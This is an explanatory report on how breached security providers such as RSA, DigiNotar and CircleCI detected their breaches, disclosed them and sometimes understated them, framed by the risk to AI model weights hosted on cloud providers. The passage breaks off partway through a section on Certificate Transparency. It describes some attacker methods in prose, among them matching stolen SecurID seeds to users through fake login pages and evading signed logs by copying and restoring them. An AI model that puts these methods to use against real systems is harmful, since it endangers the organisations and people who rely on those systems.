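# How breached security providers detect and disclose: five cases and their meaning for hosted AI model weights

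## What is a trust provider, and what must its customers learn after a breach?

A trust provider is a company whose keys, certificates, credentials or login service other organisations rely on for their own security. Ministries, banks and software firms use such companies to confirm that a website, or a person logging in, is genuine. This saves work and often improves security, but an intruder who gets into the provider may be able to get into its customers too, and most customers will find out only if the provider notices and tells them. RSA, DigiNotar, Okta, LastPass and Microsoft all suffered breaches of this type between 2011 and 2023.

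### Why one breach reaches many customers

When a company relies on a provider to check its users' logins instead of checking them itself, its systems admit anyone who presents a valid proof of identity from that provider. A thief with the provider's secrets can create valid proofs and get in even if the customer has careful staff, long passwords and fully updated machines.

A break-in at one certificate authority can endanger websites whose owners have never dealt with it. Certificate authorities are the companies that vouch for websites, and a browser accepts certificates from a built-in list of them. ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's network security agency on the 2011 breach of the authority DigiNotar, put that list at about 600 authorities. Any of them could issue a certificate for any website. DigiNotar's intruder made false certificates for hundreds of sites, including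 Google and Skype.

A single key had a similar reach at Microsoft. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, the intruders could open essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service by combining a key the company had created in 2016 with a flaw in how it checked logins. They entered the accounts of 22 organisations and about 500 individuals. Microsoft believed that they had deliberately kept the number low to reduce the risk of detection, so the count of victims is a poor guide to how many customers were at risk.

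### What the five companies held

RSA held the secrets used to generate its customers' login codes. Its SecurID product uses a token, a small device that shows a constantly changing code. Each token contains a secret number, the seed, which the customer's login server also holds and uses to compute the same code. Anyone with a copy of the seed can compute the codes too, though a thief still has to work out whose token uses that seed and usually needs a PIN. Tens of millions of people used these tokens in 2011.

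DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that issues digital certificates. A certificate is a file that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key and carries the authority's digital signature. The browser checks that signature before it treats the connection as secure. An attacker who has a false certificate and can intercept the traffic can pose as the website and read whatever the visitor sends.

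Okta sells a login service, which handles users' login sessions. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes how such services work. When a user tries to open an application, it redirects them to the login service. The service checks the password and any second proof, then issues a token, here a piece of data that proves the user has logged in. The application checks the token and lets the user in. One login can open many applications. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so a thief who copies one from a live session gets in without the password or second proof, because the user has already supplied both.

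LastPass stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. Each vault opens with a master password that stays on the customer's device and is never sent to LastPass, according to the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), which fined the company. The ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025) found that a thief copied the personal data of about 1.6 million UK customers, but that the passwords in the stolen vaults stayed encrypted. A thief who has a copy of a vault can still make unlimited guesses at its master password.

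As a cloud provider, Microsoft held signing keys, which are secret numbers used to make digital signatures that other systems accept as proof of origin. The login service signs every token it issues, and applications check the signature. A thief with the signing key can make new tokens in any user's name. The Cyber Safety Review Board called these keys a cloud provider's "crown jewels". Customers can do little to guard them. In the division of duties that Galluzzo and Regenscheid give as an example, only the provider issues and signs tokens.

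A frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) is in a similar position if it keeps its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a cloud provider's machines. An intruder who compromises the provider may also reach its customers' data. The lab may then depend on the provider to notice and report the theft, even though nobody can cancel copied weights the way they can cancel a stolen key.

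### Six facts a customer needs

CircleCI, a sixth company, is a useful model of what to report. It builds and deploys other firms' software, so it stores the keys to their systems. In December 2022 an intruder copied many of those keys. CircleCI's incident report (CircleCI, 2023) covered everything customers needed to know to act.

| Fact | What a customer can do with it | What CircleCI reported |
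|---|---|---|
| That a breach happened | Assign staff, and save logs before they expire | Email and public notice on 4 January 2023 |
| What the intruder took | Replace the exposed secrets first | Keys, tokens and stored settings for customers' outside systems |
| Since when | Search logs from the right date | Infected laptop on 16 December; access to live systems on 19 December; copying on 22 December |
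| Whether the intruder is out | Decide whether it is safe to store new secrets there | Last recorded activity on 22 December; exposed machines replaced on 4 January |
| How the intruder got in | Look for the same malware or weakness at home | Malware on an engineer's laptop copied a session that had already passed two-step login |
| What to change | Start the repair | Replace every secret stored with CircleCI |

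CircleCI's first email, reprinted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *CircleCI’s unnoticed holiday security breach*, contained much less. It told customers to replace all their secrets immediately and search their logs from 21 December. The later report moved the start of that search back to 16 December, so a customer who had acted promptly would have had to search again. The email was still worth sending because, although it gave no account of the theft, it told customers what to replace, which was enough to start the slowest part of the work. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023), one customer's own record, puts the time to repair at 673 hours, or four weeks, not counting any delay in the warning.

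Customers of the five companies often had to act with some of these facts missing. RSA's March 2011 note to customers, *Required Actions for SecurID Installations*, urged immediate action but described the loss only as "certain information" about SecurID. *RSA Breach Notification* (Mohan, 2011) relayed the news to readers of a security monitoring site, one of whom objected that "recent" could mean months ago. Another quoted a colleague's view that if the thieves had the seeds, the only lasting cure was to replace every device. A customer with thousands of devices had no sound basis for choosing between replacing them all and waiting.

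Wrong information from a breached provider can do as much harm as missing information. In 2023, Microsoft's early advice led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to suspect that the intruders were stealing tokens from phones and other devices. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the centre spent the first two days of its investigation gathering as many of the victims' devices as it could, but the theory turned out to be wrong. DigiNotar itself had no full record of the false certificates, so browser makers could not block them one by one. ENISA concluded that the only remedy was to stop accepting any DigiNotar certificates, which caused serious problems for many Dutch websites.

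Most of these facts come from logs, a system's stored records of who did what and when. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that in many real cases of token theft or forgery, the only way to detect the intruder was to watch account activity and examine the cloud provider's logs. Provider and customer usually hold different parts of the record. CircleCI could tell customers when the thief copied their keys, but it could not know whether the thief had then used them on other companies' systems, because any traces of that use were in those systems' logs.

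### Measuring the delays

Three intervals matter to a customer, and each has its own start and end.

Suppose a certificate company finds signs of an intruder on 24 March and confirms a break-in the same day. The earliest trace of the intruder in its logs dates from 3 March. On 2 April it warns customers and says the intruder reached only a test server. On 20 May it announces that the intruder also copied a backup containing every customer's keys, and no later finding changes that account.

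| Delay | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing delay | First known intrusion into the provider's systems | The provider recognises that its own systems were breached | 3 to 24 March: 21 days |
| Notice delay | That recognition | First warning to affected customers | 24 March to 2 April: 9 days |
| Full-account delay | That first warning | A description of the breach's extent that later stood | 2 April to 20 May: 48 days |

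Customers in the example had no warning at all for 30 days, and then a false picture for 48 more.

The date of recognition is the hardest to establish. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), the common guidance of Europe's privacy regulators, treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. The test is sensible but leaves room for argument. A customer alerted CircleCI to suspicious activity on 29 December. CircleCI knew the next day that somebody had compromised that customer's token, and by 4 January it had worked out the scope of the intrusion. Dating recognition to 30 December gives a noticing delay of 14 days and a notice delay of five, while dating it to 4 January gives a noticing delay of 19 days and no notice delay. The sum is 19 days either way. A provider that dates its own recognition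 late will therefore seem to have warned its customers quickly, so it helps to look at both figures together.

The start date marks the earliest trace that anyone found, but an intruder may have been inside for some time before leaving a trace that survived. A measured noticing delay is therefore a minimum. If the invented company later found an older log showing the same intruder on 10 February, its noticing delay would double to 42 days.

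Microsoft gave 15 May as the start date of the 2023 intrusion. The State Department raised the alarm on 16 June, and Microsoft's standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days, so the logs would have reached back only to about the published start date. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may therefore have begun earlier. Dates for individual victims also changed. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that the intruders had entered the department's mail on 21 June, but audit logs later showed that they had been there on 6 June.

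The security industry's nearest equivalent to the noticing delay is "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is present before detection. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported a worldwide median of 14 days for the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Those cases cover victims of all kinds, and the start of dwell time has the same weakness as the start of the noticing delay.

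### Three kinds of understated disclosure

An understated disclosure is a statement that makes a breach look smaller or less harmful than it was, whether or not the provider knew better. The customer is worse off either way, but how much blame the provider deserves and what might prevent a repeat depend on how the statement came about.

Some understatements are honest early errors. The date that Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department was wrong by two weeks, but it seems to be such an error because the Board did not suggest that Microsoft knew the right date at the time. Providers that disclose quickly will make some errors, but waiting until they were sure of everything would leave customers exposed for longer. Incident-reporting rules allow for early errors. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a format for firms'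 reports to authorities that includes a field for changes since the previous report. The format also separates initial, intermediate and final reports, partly to show how much confidence the information deserves, according to the BIS, the central banks' own bank. Staged disclosure, in which each statement adds to or corrects the last, can be proper. The best evidence of an honest error is dated investigation notes showing that the provider learned the truth after it made the statement. It also helps if the original statement admitted uncertainty or the provider corrected it quickly.

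Other statements are literally true but misleading. RSA's open letter of March 2011 may be an example. Its chairman wrote that the stolen information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on SecurID customers, but might weaken the product's protection "as part of a broader attack". A hurried reader could take this to mean that the codes were still safe. Yet the sentence might be defensible even if the thieves had the seeds, because an attacker also needs a user's name and PIN to log in. To judge whether RSA meant to reassure customers more than the facts allowed, one would need to know what its investigators had found by the day of the letter and whether earlier drafts were plainer. Customers' reactions at the time are evidence only of the letter's effect.

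Third, a provider may discover an error in what it has published and leave it uncorrected. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the intruders had obtained its signing key. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but it did not correct the post until March 2024. To an outsider this would have looked like an honest early error that was corrected slowly. Telling the two apart requires knowing when the company learned of its mistake, which Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in an interview in November 2023. Microsoft had earlier told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, with good reason, since customers who believe that a provider has found the cause of a break-in will tend to assume that it has also closed the way in.

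## What did RSA tell its customers in 2011, and what did it leave out?

RSA warned its customers quickly, two weeks after the first known malicious email and about a day after its managers confirmed a theft. But it did not say publicly whether the thieves had the seeds, the secret numbers used to generate the login codes. Most of the decisions customers had to make depended on that.

### How the device and the server compute the same code

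Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained the mechanism the day after RSA's announcement, in *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011). Each device contains a clock and its own seed, K. Every 30 to 60 seconds it puts K and the current time, T, through a keyed hash function, H, a formula whose output should not allow anyone to work back to K. The device displays the result, H(K, T), as a code. To log in, the user types a username, the code and usually a PIN. The server then takes four steps:

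1. It looks up the username to find the serial number of that user's device.
2. It looks up the serial number to find the device's seed.
3. It computes H(K, T) from the seed and its own clock, and compares the result with the code.
4. It checks the PIN.

The device and the server never exchange the seed. The security firm Secureworks, now part of Sophos, pointed out in *RSA compromise* that a correct code proves only that somebody knows the seed, not that the user has the device. The seed is 128 bits long, which is far too long to guess.

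A thief with a file of seeds still has to match them to users, and Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack* described two fairly easy ways to do it. The thief could pose as an administrator, send the victim to a fake login page, and identify the seed from a couple of successive codes the victim entered there. Or the thief could ask for the device's serial number, supposedly for a security audit, and look it up in the stolen file.

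A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if a thief held 40 million seeds, one code observed at a known time would match about 40 of them. A second code would almost certainly narrow these to one. The fake page could collect the PIN at the same time, and Secureworks noted that some installations did not require a PIN.

### From the first email to the announcement

*How We Found the File That Was Used to Hack RSA* (Mikko, 2011), a post from the security firm F-Secure, dated the email to 3 March. It went to one employee of EMC, RSA's parent company, with copies to three others. The attached spreadsheet, "2011 Recruitment plan", exploited a flaw in Adobe Flash that had no fix yet and gave the intruders remote control of the machine. RSA's Uri Rivner later described the rest of the attack in a blog post, which the security writer Carr (2011) broke into steps in *18 Days From 0day to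 8K*. The intruders stole the credentials of more privileged staff, gathered data on internal servers, compressed and encrypted it, and sent it to a hacked machine at a hosting company.

Two former RSA executives, Sam Curry and David Castignola, described the detection ten years later in *Season 3 / Episode 116* of Malicious Life, a podcast made in collaboration with Wired. On Monday 14 March, an employee saw unusual data leaving the network and shut down production. RSA then opened its own copy of the encrypted file and found secret SecurID material inside. By the morning of Wednesday 16 March, its managers were certain there had been a breach. One of them said, "We don't have to say anything", because no law or contract required RSA to disclose it. Art Coviello, who ran the company, overruled him, and RSA announced the breach 21 hours later.

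The date on which RSA recognised the breach is less certain than this suggests. In the podcast's second part, Cybereason's *RSA Breach*, Curry said that analysts had been watching a group of intruders, knew their working hours and lunch breaks, and planned to remove them on 15 March. The analysts then found a second, more skilled group, which had hacked the first. Learning the first group's routine would have taken more than one evening, so RSA probably knew of some intrusion before 14 March. Curry believed that both groups worked from China, and the Cyber Safety Review Board later cited a reported link between RSA's intruders and the group that attacked Microsoft in 2023.

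The start date is uncertain too. Curry remembered an incident in mid-February, during RSA's conference, that staff thought they had contained, but he did not say whether it involved the same intruders. Carr suspected in 2011 that the intrusion had lasted longer than RSA implied, but he took his start date of 28 February from a Twitter account that a reader of his post called fake.

### Was the assurance false?

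On 17 March, EMC attached Coviello's open letter and a customer note to a filing with the US securities regulator. In the filing, EMC (2011) told investors that it did not expect the attack to have a material effect on its finances. Coviello's letter gave no date for the attack beyond "recently".

Coviello's assurance that the theft did not enable a "successful direct attack" was probably true, strictly speaking, because a thief with the seeds would still need a PIN. But companies bought SecurID so that a stolen password would not be enough to get in. If a thief can compute the codes, the PIN is the only secret left, and one careless employee can give it away. His warning that the theft might "reduce the effectiveness" of the product understated that risk.

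So the assurance was misleading. By Castignola's account, RSA had already seen that the stolen file contained secret SecurID material. It did not yet know whether the thieves also had the key to decrypt the file. Coviello could have written more plainly that thieves had taken encrypted SecurID secrets and that RSA did not yet know whether they could read them. This reading relies on memories ten years old, and Castignola did not use the word "seeds", but seeds fit his description better than anything else RSA held.

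RSA's next statement was also indirect. Rich (2011) reported in *RSA Releases (Almost) More Information* on 21 March that RSA was sending customers a second note and a list of questions and answers, and urged the company to "come clean". One question was whether the thieves had taken the customer's token records. RSA did not answer yes or no, as Carr (2011) pointed out in *Breach of Trust*. It repeated that an attacker would also need information only the customer held. The blog Securology (2011) concluded from the same document on 22 March that the thieves had the seeds.

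Carr's further claim that RSA had in effect admitted to losing everything it held on SecurID does not follow. A thief who lacks the customer's information may also lack some of RSA's, and the former executives said that the employee who cut the connection stopped the copying about halfway through.

On 1 April RSA published Rivner's post, "Anatomy of an Attack", which explained how the intruders had got in. Wanner (2011), in *RSA/EMC*, summarised it for other security staff. But iTnews' *Phishing and Flash flaw bagged RSA* noted that the post added nothing about what the intruders had taken. Coviello also held a private call with security analysts on 1 April, according to eWeek's *RSA's SecurID Breach Started with Phishing Email*.

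### What customers could do

RSA's note of 17 March made nine recommendations. Some would have helped against a thief who had the seeds, but RSA did not explain why and mixed them with general advice on social media and software updates.

| Customer's task | With RSA's first note |
|---|---|
| Strengthen PINs and passwords | Possible: RSA recommended strict policies for both |
| Prepare staff and help desks for tricks | Mostly possible: RSA warned against giving out usernames and credentials, but did not mention serial numbers |
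| Search for intruders | Partly possible: RSA advised watching for changes in access rights, but gave no date to search from |
| Separate exposed devices from safe ones | Impossible: RSA gave no serial numbers or manufacturing dates |
| Decide whether to replace devices | A guess: RSA neither confirmed nor denied the loss of seeds |

Even experts made different guesses about the danger. Bellovin listed a stolen seed database among the possibilities but thought flaws in RSA's administrative software were a more likely problem, because he expected a company like RSA to have protected its keys well. Secureworks told customers to assume the worst, including that the thieves knew which seeds belonged to which company.

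The US National Security Agency also went beyond RSA's advice. Its Information Assurance Directorate (2011) suggested that users phone an administrator before logging in remotely, and that administrators check past logins with each user. It also suggested generating codes with smartphone software instead of the devices. The agency acknowledged that a phone is easier to hack than a SecurID device, so this last suggestion makes little sense unless the agency thought the devices' seeds might have been stolen.

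Customers with enough money could switch to another company's devices. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman reportedly did so immediately after the March news, according to eWeek's *Northrop Grumman, L-3 Communications Hacked via Cloned RSA SecurID Tokens*. Most customers could not switch so easily, and in late May *RSA Breach Fallout* (2011), also by Bellovin, still discussed whether they should get new devices, change PINs or isolate their login servers.

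### Why RSA withheld the detail

RSA said it withheld details because more specific information "could enable others to try to compromise" its customers' systems, as quoted in Redmond Magazine's *RSA Issues Customer Guidelines* (2011). This is a good argument for withholding some details. Instructions for matching seeds to users would have helped any criminal who later got hold of the file. If the thieves had the file but not its key, they might also have learned what to steal next from a public discussion of the key. Curry said that intruders came back about five weeks after the first attack, and failed only because RSA's network was still shut down.

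The argument for silence is much weaker for the fact customers most needed to know, that seeds had been stolen. The thieves could see what kind of file they had taken. Bellovin argued in May that if the attackers were as advanced as RSA claimed, they could work out the rest themselves. Outsiders had inferred the loss of seeds within five days, so continued silence mainly disadvantaged customers who did not follow security blogs.

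Some customers may have heard more in private. Carr, citing a confidential source, wrote that RSA notified customers individually under non-disclosure agreements, and the podcast also mentions such agreements during the weeks of calls that followed. Curry said he answered customers' questions directly. If so, RSA told some customers things it did not tell the public, and this favoured customers important enough to get a meeting.

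The supply of replacement devices may also have limited what RSA disclosed. The seed inside a finished device can't be changed, so RSA would have had to replace the device itself, and about 40 million were in use. eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* cites an analyst's estimate that each replacement would cost $1.30, or about $52 million in total. EMC, which Castignola described as a company of more than $20 billion, could afford that. Time was probably the tighter limit, since RSA was rebuilding its own systems and the NSA warned that remedies might take a while. A plain statement in March would have made every customer ask for new devices at once. RSA did not give this reason in its March or June letters, so this is an inference.

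Fear of losing business played a part in the discussions. Castignola recalled expecting damage to "every deal, every renewal", and SecurID accounted for just over half of RSA's business. Carr accused the company of playing down the breach to protect EMC's share price, but he had no internal evidence for this, and the same managers had just rejected a suggestion to keep quiet altogether.

### Lockheed Martin and the June letter

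The defence contractor Lockheed Martin detected an intruder in its network on 21 May. It disabled remote access the same day and later told all 133,000 employees to reset their passwords, according to Dark Reading's *Lockheed Martin Suffers Massive Cyberattack*. EMC said it was "premature to speculate", but Lockheed then called the RSA theft "a direct contributing factor", The Register (2011) reported. Officials said the intruders had combined stolen RSA data with other techniques to work out the password of a contractor with access. This was the "broader attack" Coviello had mentioned in March. Lockheed said it had stopped the intruders before they reached important data.

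Coviello wrote to customers again on 6 June, 81 days after his first letter. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) printed the text. He confirmed that the attackers had used information from RSA against Lockheed, and offered to replace the SecurID tokens of customers who used them to protect corporate networks and intellectual property. He offered consumer-focused businesses, such as banks, help with additional login checks. In an interview he widened the offer to "virtually every customer we have".

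He also disclosed that RSA had thought the thieves were probably after defence secrets, and so had been speeding up the replacement of defence companies' devices. RSA had not mentioned this motive in its March letter or note, so a small defence supplier outside RSA's circle of contacts had no way to know that it was a likely target. Even Lockheed still had tens of thousands of devices to replace.

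Lockheed is usually said to have replaced 45,000 SecurID tokens. Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* attributed that figure to a Lockheed spokesperson, who said the tokens were for staff who regularly connected from outside. Packet Storm's *March RSA Hack Hits Lockheed, Remote Systems Breached* cites an unnamed source who gave 90,000 as the size of an order. Both figures could be right if Lockheed ordered more tokens than it first sent out, but 45,000 is the better-supported count of tokens replaced by early June.

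In the June letter, Coviello still described the stolen data only as "certain information". He presented the offer as a response to customers' lower tolerance for risk and insisted that the Lockheed attack revealed no new weakness in SecurID. Two days later, Schwartz (2011) reported in *Schwartz On Security* that many customers were still confused about what the attackers had stolen. Most customers therefore waited 81 days for the offer of a remedy and longer for a full account.

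In the 2021 podcast, Curry contradicted the June letter. He said that RSA reviewed the evidence in October 2011 and concluded that the intruders who returned in the spring had come for the decryption key. This meant they had never had it, he said, and the breach was "probably a non-event". RSA decided not to publish this because customers had already dealt with the risk and another round of headlines might do more harm, according to Curry. In testimony to Congress that October, RSA was still using the phrase "certain information".

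Curry's version deserves some caution because he was defending his own record, on a podcast produced with his employer at the time, and because intruders may return to a network for many reasons. RSA's confirmation in June is stronger evidence, because it went against the company's interest and matched what Lockheed said. Curry also did not explain how attackers could have used the data against Lockheed if they couldn't read it. But if he is right, RSA let customers who had spent months replacing devices keep believing that thieves had their seeds.

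## How did the DigiNotar breach stay undisclosed for six weeks?

RSA told its customers too little about its breach, and DigiNotar said nothing to its own for six weeks. On 19 July 2011, DigiNotar discovered that an intruder had used its servers to issue false certificates. It revoked (declared invalid) the ones it could identify and believed it had contained the breach. Outsiders could not see which certificates it had issued. The breach became public on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a browser warning on a Google forum.

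### How the intruder got in

Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, began investigating on 30 August, first for DigiNotar and later also for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the firm's final report, found that the intruder took over two public web servers on 17 June. One ran DotNetNuke, a program for building websites, which had a known flaw. Security experts had warned about old versions of the program in 2009, before VASCO bought DigiNotar, according to a court ruling reported by the Dutch technology site Computable.

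The intruder moved from the web servers to a database server on the office network and then, on 1 July, to the servers that signed certificates. Staff needed a hand scan and a PIN to enter the room where the signing servers were kept, but these checks did not prevent access over the network. One administrator's login opened all the signing servers, and its password was weak, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011).

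DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device, and staff had to unlock each key with a smartcard and a PIN. But some keys stayed unlocked all the time, because the servers used them to sign routine lists of revoked certificates. The intruder could therefore sign false certificates without stealing a key.

| Date (2011) | The intruder | DigiNotar |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Takes over two web servers | Does not notice |
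| 1 July | Reaches the signing servers | Does not notice |
| 10 July | Issues the first 283 false certificates | Its automatic check is out of order |
| 18 July | Issues 124 more | Does not notice |
| 19 July | Still has access | Repairs the check; finds and revokes 128 |
| 20 July | Another 124 appear | Finds 129 more, and a boastful message from the intruder |
| 27 July | Last known activity was three days earlier | Revokes another 75; receives a report from outside consultants |
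| 28 July | Has been testing a false Yahoo certificate | Learns that the tests came from Iran |
| 4 August | Mass interception begins in Iran | Does not notice |
| 29 August | Interception continues until evening | Revokes the Google certificate after a government team calls |

DigiNotar took at least 32 days to notice the breach. Its automatic check, which compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records, was not working on 11 July. If it had been, DigiNotar could have stopped the attackers before they issued the last 248 false certificates, but the Google certificate they later used in Iran already existed by then.

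### When did DigiNotar notice?

Some accounts say that DigiNotar detected the breach a month earlier, on 19 June. That date comes from a timeline at the end of Fox-IT's interim report, although the report's main text gives 19 July. Two Dutch ministers repeated the June date to parliament on the day the report came out, in a letter printed as Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), and Frantzen repeated it in an online diary for security staff. If the June date were right, DigiNotar would have noticed the intruder within two days and then kept quiet for ten weeks.

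The June date is almost certainly a slip. According to the timeline, the daily check for certificates without matching records detected the breach, but on 19 June the intruder had not yet issued any certificates. The interim report's text also misdates DigiNotar's revocation of the Google certificate to 29 July, while its timeline and the final report both give 29 August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues, who had DigiNotar's incident reports and interviewed the people involved, settled on 19 July, the date VASCO had also given.

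### Why a missed certificate kept working

DigiNotar revoked 332 certificates in three rounds in July. Fox-IT later recovered the same number of false certificates from the servers' databases, so DigiNotar seems to have revoked all the false certificates still in its databases. But the logs recorded 531. The intruder had deleted the database records of the others, including the Google certificate.

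DigiNotar could not revoke those certificates individually because revoking a certificate requires its serial number, and the logs recorded only names. But it could have compared the two totals and seen that certificates were missing. Fox-IT had the full count within a week of starting work.

A browser can check whether a certificate is still valid by sending its serial number to the authority that issued it. DigiNotar's server answered "revoked" for numbers on its list of revoked certificates and "good" for numbers it did not recognise, as the technical standard then prescribed. Between 30 July and 29 August, it answered "good" 654,313 times for the false Google certificate. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to reject every number missing from its records. The company could have made this change in July without telling anyone about the breach.

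The 654,313 responses went to 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT sampled the others and found mainly relays and proxies, which people in Iran may have been using to hide their location. The number of victims is uncertain because several people can share an address, one person can use several addresses, and some old browsers never sent a request.

The attackers probably planted false entries in the directories that translate website names into internet addresses, so that people trying to reach Google reached the attackers' machines instead. They could then read emails, collect passwords, and use a victim's mailbox to reset the passwords of other accounts. Fox-IT would have needed data from Google to tell whether the attackers used the logins they had intercepted.

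Chrome detected the attack because Google had built in an extra check on certificates for its own websites. Users of other browsers saw no warning.

### Why a clean log proved nothing

Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight signing servers. The intruder had full control of these servers, which also ran the logging program, and could have deleted log entries. Suspicious entries were still clues, but a lack of them did not rule out misuse.

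The log files had one safeguard, a digital signature on each block of entries, and all but two files passed the check. Hoogstraaten and colleagues noted that the intruder could have evaded it by copying the log and the database, issuing false certificates, and then restoring the copies. The restored files would have been correctly signed, with no trace of those certificates. Logging had also stopped for eight hours on 2 July on the server that issued government certificates. In the interim report, Prins had cited that server's intact logs as a point in its favour, but the final report did not rely on them.

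Fox-IT could clear only the certificates for card payments in shops. The smartcard for their key had reportedly been in a vault throughout, out of reach of anyone on the network. DigiNotar had no record of when staff had used the other cards.

Even certificates from before the break-in were suspect, because the intruder might have been able to make false ones with the same serial numbers and dates. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), a Dutch court, held that DigiNotar's certificates for legal signatures were no longer reliable, partly because nobody could establish what the intruder had done. The court did not require proof of actual misuse. Fox-IT advised other certificate authorities to keep logs on a separate machine, if necessary behind a connection that lets data through in only one direction.

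### What browser makers could have done in July

Comodo, another certificate authority, had reported a similar incident promptly four months earlier. On 15 March 2011 an intruder used a partner company's account to obtain nine false certificates, including some for Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo noticed almost immediately and revoked them. The next evening it told Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. On 22 March Mozilla released versions of Firefox that rejected the certificates, according to its *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011).

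At the same pace, a call from DigiNotar on 20 July would have led to a block by about 26 July, nine days before the mass interception began. But DigiNotar's list of fraudulent certificates was incomplete, so browser makers could have stopped the attack on Gmail only by rejecting every certificate issued since the break-in or by distrusting the company altogether. Both options were technically possible, but browser makers might have hesitated if DigiNotar had assured them that the breach was over.

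A warning would still have helped. Mozilla asked Comodo to watch its validity checks for signs that anyone was using the false certificates. If DigiNotar had watched its own checks, it would probably have seen the flood of queries about an unknown serial number soon after 4 August. Google could also have looked for interception. The certificates DigiNotar revoked in July almost certainly included some for Google, since the first false certificate was for Google and its record survived.

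Browser makers can know about a breach before the public does. Mozilla kept the Comodo incident quiet until its update was ready, partly because it feared that attackers would block the update. It later called this "the wrong decision" and said it should have informed users sooner.

### What VASCO said once the breach was public

VASCO, the security company that had bought DigiNotar in January 2011, issued a statement on 30 August, 42 days after DigiNotar detected the breach. *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011) says that an outside audit concluded in July that all the false certificates had been revoked, but that at least one unrevoked certificate had since been found. VASCO expected the impact to be "minimal" because DigiNotar's website certificates had brought in less than €100,000 in six months.

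That was a poor measure of the harm, even to VASCO's shareholders. In *Letter issued by VASCO on September 5, 2011*, VASCO's chairman, Hunt (2011), still expected no significant effect on the company's future revenue. A month later VASCO (2011) estimated its losses at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, before any claims for damages.

VASCO also said that DigiNotar's work for the Dutch government was "completely unaffected". DigiNotar had no sound basis for this claim, though its managers may have believed it. Its consultants had reported on 27 July that the intruder had administrator rights on two signing servers, and the same login opened the server for government certificates.

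Others relied on similar assurances. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* says the Dutch government's computer emergency team thought the government's certificates were safe and asked Mozilla to keep accepting them, which Mozilla did. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later recalled that a Dutch official had said on 31 August that there was no doubt about the security of DigiD, the login for public services. On 2 September, Fox-IT told the government that the intruder might have compromised its certificates as well. Mozilla then stopped accepting them.

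DigiNotar also reported too few false certificates. It first reported a "couple dozen", according to the security site Securelist, and then told Mozilla there were more than 200, although it had revoked 332 in July. The first figure may have been a count of websites, since many of the certificates shared a name. The Dutch state published Fox-IT's count of 531 on 5 September, and later work did not change it, so the full-account delay was six days. The true total may be higher, because Fox-IT also found serial numbers it could not match to any certificate.

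### Did DigiNotar have to tell anyone?

VASCO said that DigiNotar had followed "all relevant rules and procedures". DigiNotar may well have complied with the law. After the breach, the ministers promised the Tweede Kamer a bill that would make companies report such incidents, which suggests that there had been no general duty to report them. The ministers also said that DigiNotar had never informed the government of the break-in. ENISA noted that DigiNotar had not promptly told its customers either.

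Staatsblad's *Besluit van 17 september 2013 tot wijziging van het Besluit elektronische handtekeningen* (2013), a government decree, introduced the first new reporting duty. It required certificate authorities to report serious breaches affecting certificates for legal signatures within 24 hours of discovery. It did not cover website certificates, the kind the attackers had used in Iran, because the underlying law did not apply to them. Wider European reporting rules followed later.

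Investigators paid less attention to DigiNotar's decision to keep quiet than to the government's response. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how public bodies protected their digital communication with citizens, and Fox-IT confined itself to the technical facts. Hoogstraaten and colleagues reported that DigiNotar's staff thought they had contained the incident by the end of July. That helps explain why the company said nothing in August, but not why it said nothing between 19 and 27 July, when it kept finding more false certificates, or why it did not warn anyone on 28 July after learning of the tests from Iran.

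DigiNotar's managers may have feared that browser makers would drop the company, which would have destroyed its website certificate business. There is no direct evidence of this, and the Comodo case should have reassured them, because Mozilla continued to trust Comodo after that company promptly reported its breach. When Mozilla dropped DigiNotar, the first reason it gave was "failure to notify". One reader commented that punishing Comodo as well would only have taught certificate authorities to hide their mistakes.

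### The end of DigiNotar

On the night of 2 to 3 September, the Dutch government took control of DigiNotar's certificate systems. It withdrew trust in the company the next day, and most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar did the same. The telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

The government could not simply switch off the tens of thousands of DigiNotar certificates in use, because many computers relied on them to exchange data with each other. At the ministers' request, Microsoft delayed an update in the Netherlands to give organisations more time to replace their certificates. If DigiNotar had warned these organisations in July, they could have started replacing them six weeks earlier.

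### Certificate Transparency

In 2013 engineers at Google published a design for public certificate logs, called Certificate Transparency. It lets outsiders see what an authority issues, even if the authority is dishonest or does not know that it has been hacked. It works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to public logs, including some run by other organisations.
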